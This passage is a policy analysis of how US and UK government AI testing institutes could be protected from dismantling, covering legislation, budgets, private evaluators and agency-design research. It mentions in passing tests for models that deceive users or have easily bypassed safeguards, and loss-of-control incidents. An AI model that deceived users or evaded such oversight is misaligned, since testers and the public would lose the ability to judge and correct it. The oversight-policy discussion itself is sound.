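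The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the UK institute opened, so legislators can act without government testers. But comparing countries cannot show whether testers delay laws. The UK has a large institute and no law on frontier models, while the United States has a small institute and no federal law requiring tests. If the reassurance testers provide were the main obstacle to legislation, Congress should have found it easier to legislate than Parliament did.

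The reply is much weaker when testers cannot publish, as with the US institute after June 2026. Secret results can still inform a president, but most legislators and voters cannot use them to argue for a law. The public hears that the government tests AI models but learns too little to judge whether the tests are adequate, which is close to the situation the objection describes.

### Private evaluators as a substitute

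Governments might need fewer testers of their own if independent organisations did the work. METR, an American nonprofit that measures the abilities of frontier models, published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. A nonprofit does not lose its staff or its freedom to publish when a new president takes office. But it has no more right than the US institute to examine an unreleased model, and it depends even more on developers' consent because it lacks government backing.

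In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic planned to offer them desks, badges and company laptops, according to an Associated Press report published by New Jersey 101.5, *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*. Altman quickly promised to do the same at OpenAI.

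These evaluators could see what pre-release tests miss, such as how a company uses its strongest models internally. The UK institute's directors raised that concern in their November letter to Burnham. Months before a model was ready to test, an evaluator in the building might notice that researchers had stopped checking the AI-written code used to build it.

A company that lets evaluators work in its offices can also withdraw their access. By contrast, the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants have a legal right to be there. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff may also become reluctant to criticise them. Publishing the terms of access, including who pays the evaluators and what they may report without the company's approval, would make the company's promises of access easier to judge.

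According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argued in November that private testers were useful to developers but could not take over the government's reviews, because they lacked the capacity and the necessary security clearances. Clearances matter most for weapons testing, because an evaluator may need secret information to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build, for example, a radiological weapon. They matter much less for testing whether a model deceives its users or whether its safeguards are easy to bypass.

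Both shortages could shrink, since governments already give clearances to contractors and private organisations could hire more people if they had steady income. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a way to provide that income. Developers that opted in would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Neutral assignment would prevent developers from replacing strict auditors with lenient ones, as they can when they choose and pay their own.

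The proposal exaggerates when it says that safety claims rely entirely on developers and the evaluators they select, because the US and UK institutes also test models. Its fees have a more serious weakness, since a developer that expected a bad audit could decline to join. Congress could make the scheme compulsory, but the scheme would then face the same lobbying and risk of repeal as other rules.

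Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with 11 bipartisan co-sponsors, licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers' safety plans, governance and risk monitoring (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or release if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, including a loss of control that harmed nobody, according to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

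The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether the assessors remained independent of the companies they assess. Those reports might reveal that an assessor got most of its income from one developer, but they would be less likely to reveal that an honest assessor had run poor tests, unless the officials checking its work could test a model themselves.

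## What makes an institute hard to dismantle

Legal access to models helps only while a government keeps its institute open, pays the staff and lets them publish. Entrenchment means arrangements that make this support difficult or slow to withdraw. Neither AI institute has much of it, though some members of Congress spent much of 2026 trying to establish the American one in law.

### Why politicians bind their successors

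Moe (1989), in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, reasoned that people who create an agency expect to lose power one day, so they protect it in advance, for example by writing its tasks into law in detail or keeping its head out of a future president's reach. But rules that stop opponents from misdirecting an agency can also stop supporters from improving it. American laws also tend to need votes from people who dislike the new agency, and Moe argued that they use those votes to weaken it.

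*Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (David Lewis, 2003) examines features that protect US agencies, such as a place outside the cabinet departments, a board instead of a single head, and fixed terms for leaders. Congress was more likely to add these protections when it opposed the president, and agencies that had them lasted longer. They may have lasted longer partly because legislators take more trouble over agencies they already value.

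Other agencies became hard to overrule even without much legal protection. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) studied three US departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture earned reputations for competence and won support from farmers, reformers and businesses across both parties. Politicians often gave them what they wanted because refusing would have angered too many different groups. The Interior Department had no comparable following. An AI institute that mattered only to the developers it tests would have many contacts but little of the varied support that Carpenter found useful.

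### Laws, budget lines and required tasks

Anyone who wants to abolish a body created by statute must win a vote in the legislature. President Richard Nixon closed the White House science office, which had no statute of its own, in 1973. Congress created its successor, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, by statute in 1976. No president has closed it, although Trump left the director's post empty for almost two years in his first term.

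The US Agency for International Development had also had a basis in law since 1998. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes, dismissed nearly all its staff and moved the remaining work to the State Department, without Congress repealing the law. A statute gives supporters grounds to sue, but the experts may have other jobs by the time a court rules. A statute would bind a British government even less, because a prime minister with a majority in the Commons can usually repeal it.

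A separate budget line makes a cut visible, so the people it would hurt can object. Much depends on who those people are. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST programme created by a 1988 trade law, helps small manufacturers through centres in every state. For 2027 the administration proposed to end it, along with 89 NIST posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The House's draft spending bill kept all $175 million of the programme's funding, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026).

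The other programme, the Advanced Technology Program, shared the cost of companies' riskier research and also had a budget line. Critics called it corporate welfare. Congress replaced it in 2007 and stopped funding the replacement in 2011. An AI institute with offices in Washington and San Francisco looks more like this programme than the one with a centre in every state.

The US institute's money is less secure than either programme's was. The statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million for the institute, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the institute without departing from the statement.

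Legislators can also require a particular piece of work, so that officials who stop it break the law. A 1990 act requires the government to assess the effects of climate change on the United States at least every four years. In November 2018 the first Trump administration published an assessment whose economic findings Trump said he did not believe. In April 2025, with the act still in force, his second administration dismissed everyone writing the next one. The requirement worked while officials expected to obey it, but the act had no provision protecting the people who did the work.

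### Hosts and job protections

A new body inside a respected older agency can borrow the host's reputation and legal powers. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, the US institute could continue partly because it was in NIST, which had its own statutory duties on AI. But the Trump administration closed the software team 18F within weeks of taking office, even though 18F was part of the General Services Administration, founded in 1949. NIST's scientists had defended their director during the dispute over battery additives, and an AI institute in the same agency might get similar help. However, the institute is much newer, and its fixed-term staff have less job security.

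Job protections matter most when experts find something unwelcome. Gene Dodaro led the Government Accountability Office, which repeatedly found in 2025 that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money. He still finished his 15-year term that December. Alvin Brown of the National Transportation Safety Board also had legal protection, but Trump dismissed him. Unlike Brown's agency, Dodaro's office belongs to Congress, and only Congress can remove its head. An AI institute inside a government department would have to leave the department to copy that arrangement.

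### People who would object

Officials who rely on an institute have a reason to defend it even if they don't admire its work. When Burnham broke up the UK's technology department in July 2026, he kept the AI Security Institute whole and moved it closer to himself. It probably helped that ministers had used its findings to warn businesses that spring. The congressional committee chairs who requested studies from the Office of Technology Assessment were powerful too, but the 1994 election replaced all of them. Reliance lasts longer when it is part of a routine that successors inherit, such as a test that every department must run before it buys a model.

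Companies can defend an institute effectively when closing it would disrupt their own business. Security firms around the world use CVE, a public list of software flaws that the nonprofit Mitre runs with money from CISA. In April 2025 Mitre warned that its contract would run out the next day. Many users protested, and CISA extended the contract before it expired.

People who dislike a finding can quickly organise against the institute that published it. In 1994 the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, a US federal agency, published guidelines that cast doubt on much back surgery. Surgeons lobbied against the agency, some Republicans tried to abolish it, and Congress cut its budget by about a fifth. Other doctors and researchers helped it survive, but it stopped writing guidelines, the work that had provoked the attack.

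The US institute's supporters are fairly varied. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the institute. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, a software industry association, the business software company Workday and several AI safety advocacy groups. No frontier developer signed, but ABC News reported that OpenAI separately urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

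OpenAI's support may be sincere, because a respected government test can reassure customers. But the company risks little by supporting an institute that cannot delay a release, and signing a letter takes little effort. A developer would give better evidence of commitment by defending the institute after a damaging report on one of its own models.

Foreign partners give a government a reason to keep its institute, because abandoning shared work would lose it some influence over how other countries test AI. There is little evidence that this protects institutes. Results from the US and UK institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 became public during the American pause in publication, which suggests that the partnership helped keep some work visible. But the model was Chinese, so American officials may have had no objection. Despite the partnership, the White House reportedly asked developers that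 autumn to hold new models back from British testers.

### How the American bills fit together

In January 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California with a graduate degree in AI, announced he would try to write the institute into law. He told a House hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to set up a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that putting the institute into law was important but wanted it to focus on standards.

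On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) put it at 269 pages. The part about the institute came from an older bipartisan proposal, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft also contained rules for large developers and would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models.

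The draft would have given the institute many duties beyond testing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* lists standards, evaluations and the licensing of private auditors, with an authorisation of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Developers would also have reported serious incidents to the institute. An authorisation only allows Congress to appropriate money later, so the institute could have received these duties without the budget to carry them out.

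As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors divided most of it into smaller bills, each for the committee that covered its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The part on the institute became H.R. 9363, which Obernolte introduced on 18 June with one Democrat and three other Republicans (U.S. Congress, 2026, *AI Security and Innovation Act*). The rules for developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which he and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

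| Text | What it would do for the institute | Money authorised | When the institute's authority would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Put it in law, with standards, evaluations, incident reports and the licensing of auditors | $100m a year, 2027–2029, plus licence fees | Three years after enactment |
| H.R. 9363, as introduced | Put it in law inside NIST, with evaluations and voluntary standards but no power to regulate | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | Five years after enactment |
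| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | The sponsors' summary gives it no role and creates a new official to regulate developers | None given in the summary | Not applicable |

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money, but not if it endangered the bill's progress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, would have supported the increase, according to FedScoop.

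IFP estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000, so $20 million would pay for 57 people and nothing else. The $20 million is double what the institute received in 2026 but less than the administration had requested for 2027. Moe's account of opponents who weaken an agency while agreeing to create it doesn't fit very well, since no committee member voted against the bill. A simpler explanation is that the bill's supporters settled for a figure they thought they could pass.

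### What H.R. 9363 would protect

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), introduced by Obernolte and published by the House Science Committee, would establish the institute and its main tasks in law. The Commerce Department would have to set it up within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. Another House proposal, reproduced by BillSponsor, would create the institute only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so a future Congress could prevent its creation by withholding money.

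H.R. 9363 would give the director little protection, however. The commerce secretary would choose the director, with no fixed term and no limit on the grounds for dismissal. Officials could have replaced Collin Burns just as quickly if the bill had been law. The director could publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", which would leave the decision to the director rather than the White House. But a director who could be dismissed at any time might defer to the White House about what to publish.

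Staff would gain slightly more. The secretary could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary. Obernolte also withdrew his amendment to remove the limit of 15. Fifteen better-paid specialists would help a team of roughly 30, but a team that grew to do the Action Plan's work would soon reach the limit.

Expiry dates are common in American laws and can force legislators to review a programme, but the one in this bill could leave the institute less secure in 2031 than a body with no statute at all. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the institute's legal basis would have ended in December 2031, about nine months before the end of the last financial year for which the bill authorises money. Today an opponent has to decide to close the institute, whereas under a statute with an end date, an opponent could block the renewal and then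 argue that Congress had meant the institute to close.

The bill would also exempt information that developers give the institute from public records requests, and bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate a related activity of the company that provided it. This should make developers more willing to share unreleased models. But if the institute learned from a developer's documents that a safeguard had failed, a regulator would have to find out some other way before acting.

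That limit would matter more if the FRONTIER Act passed too. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would receive incident reports, write rules and license auditors. The June draft had assigned the incident reports and auditor licensing to the institute. Under the two later bills, one part of the Commerce Department would have the expertise on the models and another would regulate their developers, with a legal barrier between them. This would keep the institute out of disputes over penalties, but it could also shift money and senior officials' attention to the under secretary, who would need similar technical staff.

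### The 2027 budget

Gates and Szakal's slides show that NIST, the institute's parent agency, asked to increase the institute's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027. NIST's laboratory budget would fall by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House Science Committee's hearing document puts the institute's new total at $27 million. The difference comes from about $1 million of general adjustments to NIST's AI spending, which NIST appears to have included in the institute's total.

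The request would also fund 34 new posts in NIST's AI work. If most went to the institute, they could roughly double its technical staff. The request included about $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. The administration sent it to Congress in April, two months before its officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing such evaluations.

According to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, House appropriators approved their version of the spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May. The bill gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration had requested. If the final law provided the same amount, NIST would have to cut other research by more than the request proposed in order to give the institute its increase. The request would already cut quantum science by $28 million and biotechnology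 by $19 million. NIST's other scientists are the institute's most likely defenders inside the agency, but they might be less willing to defend it if it grew while their own laboratories shrank.

Kratsios told the House committee in July that the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources". He also spoke of the "important work" of testing models, though in January he had described standards as the institute's proper focus. Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face attack came between the two statements and may have changed his emphasis. His support matters because his office advises the president on research budgets. But the Commerce Department reportedly invited him and one other official to help manage the institute, so more money could bring closer White House control.

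### Before and after the new Congress

None of the smaller bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped to combine them for a vote in December. After the midterm elections, House Republicans wanted to finish before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to Inc. Russia. They had few working days left, and Crowell & Moring thought the outgoing Congress might use some of them to restrict AI chip exports.

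The institute's bill has no obvious opponents, but the package around it does. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, opposed the June draft because it would have blocked state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. So did Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had organised the April letter supporting the institute's funding. Recombining the bills could therefore lead some of the institute's strongest supporters to oppose the law that would protect it.

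Trahan may no longer need Obernolte to advance the FRONTIER Act. Late in 2026 she was rewriting the bill and considering whether to proceed without him, according to a Politico report described by Lau and colleagues. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, widen the duty to report incidents, and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build more capable AI. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes. They would make the bill stronger and more attractive to Democrats, but would not help the institute unless she also gave it a role.

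Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. According to Lewis's findings, Congress is most likely to protect an agency from the president when he belongs to the other party. But Trump can veto such a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone is present. Unless many Republicans join them, Democrats will have to offer something Trump will sign. He might sign a bill that makes the institute permanent and better funded, since his administration has supported both ideas, but probably not one that stops him from choosing its director.

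Some Democrats and their allies may prefer a new agency to the existing institute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until Congress has created a federal agency to protect the public from AI, and Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, has proposed an independent AI safety agency. A new agency could absorb the institute's testers and give them stronger powers. But it would take years to set up, and in Carpenter and Lewis's data an agency's risk of closure rose over its first five years or so.

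### What protection costs

Ministers may stop asking an institute for advice if its independence annoys them. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, has been established in law since 2011. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office. He could do this because the law did not require a forecast for that kind of announcement. Investors sold British government bonds, partly because they had no independent figures. A 2024 act now lets the office assess any major tax or spending measure without waiting for the chancellor to ask.

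The office recovered its influence because investors noticed immediately when its forecast was missing. Few people outside government would notice a missing evaluation of an AI model, so a statute alone would do less to preserve an AI institute's influence. H.R. 9363 is meant to keep the institute involved in decisions by other means. It would require the White House to include the director in any process it convened on AI policy, and it would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Such a law would have given the institute a place in White House talks on the June 2026 order, though officials could still have given the cyber tests to other agencies.

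Laws about AI also go out of date. H.R. 9363 requires the institute to work on seven security problems, including jailbreaks and the theft of models. These are sensible choices for 2026, but the list as introduced did not include AI that carries out AI research, the main subject of the UK directors' letter five months later. According to House Science Committee records, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added a task on that subject in committee one week after the bill was introduced.

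The bill handles this risk better than the FRONTIER Act does. Its director would define frontier systems by their capabilities and could revise the definition at any time. The FRONTIER Act instead uses the threshold from Biden's order, 10²⁶ training operations. According to the sponsors' summary, the new under secretary could raise that threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Officials would need that power as training methods improve. Congress could avoid the poor combination of broad tasks and narrow definitions by leaving the technical details to people who can test the models.

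The hardest objection to entrenching an institute is that it weakens democratic control. Voters who elect a new government expect it to change what public bodies do, and an institute that nobody can redirect answers mainly to its founders. Experts have their own interests and blind spots. Testers who care most about biological weapons, for example, might neglect fraud against pensioners, and a minister who told them to spend more time on fraud would be doing the job voters gave her.

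Much of the difficulty goes away if the law treats priorities and findings differently. A minister could choose which risks an institute studies but have no power over what its staff conclude or whether they publish. On this view, Peter Kyle's decision to drop bias from the UK institute's work was a legitimate political choice. The US instruction to stop publishing was much harder to justify, because voters cannot judge a government's AI policy if it hides what its own testers found. But a minister who expects a bad result can cancel the test in advance and call it a change of priorities, so a protected institute would need some money and time for tests of its own choosing.

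### Vague mandates and changeable names

Both institutes may have survived partly because their founders wrote so little about them into law. Howard Lutnick could change the American one in 2025 without a vote in Congress. If a 2023 law had named it the AI Safety Institute and required it to promote responsible AI, Trump's officials might have preferred to defund it.

In 1999 Congress similarly renewed the health research agency that had angered the surgeons as the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy" from its name and making its purpose sound less threatening to doctors. The agency kept researching which treatments work. But the new name came four years after the attack, when the agency had already given up guidelines, and giving them up probably mattered more to its survival than the name did.

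A changed name could also be a result of survival rather than a cause. Officials have a reason to rename an institute only if they have decided to keep it, so renamed institutes would look durable even if the new name did nothing to protect them. The case for vague mandates is stronger because they let the institutes change their work without waiting for a legislature. The UK institute could take on criminal misuse in 2025, and the American one could turn to Chinese models.

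The same vagueness later hurt the US institute. No law required it to lead the government's cyber tests or publish its results, so officials could take away both with an order and an instruction. Vagueness didn't protect the Office of Technology Assessment either, since its spread into subjects such as health care gave Republicans a reason to resent it. A vague mandate seems to help most when a new government is deciding what to do with an institute it did not create, and much less once that government has settled in and wants the staff to be quiet.

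Writing the institute into law would end some of this flexibility. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* noted that Trump's order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" covered only official communications and non-statutory documents. The order would therefore not have changed a name set by Congress. H.R. 9363 would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Losing the ability to change the name matters little if the law also establishes what the staff may publish, but the bill as introduced would protect their right to publish less firmly than the name.
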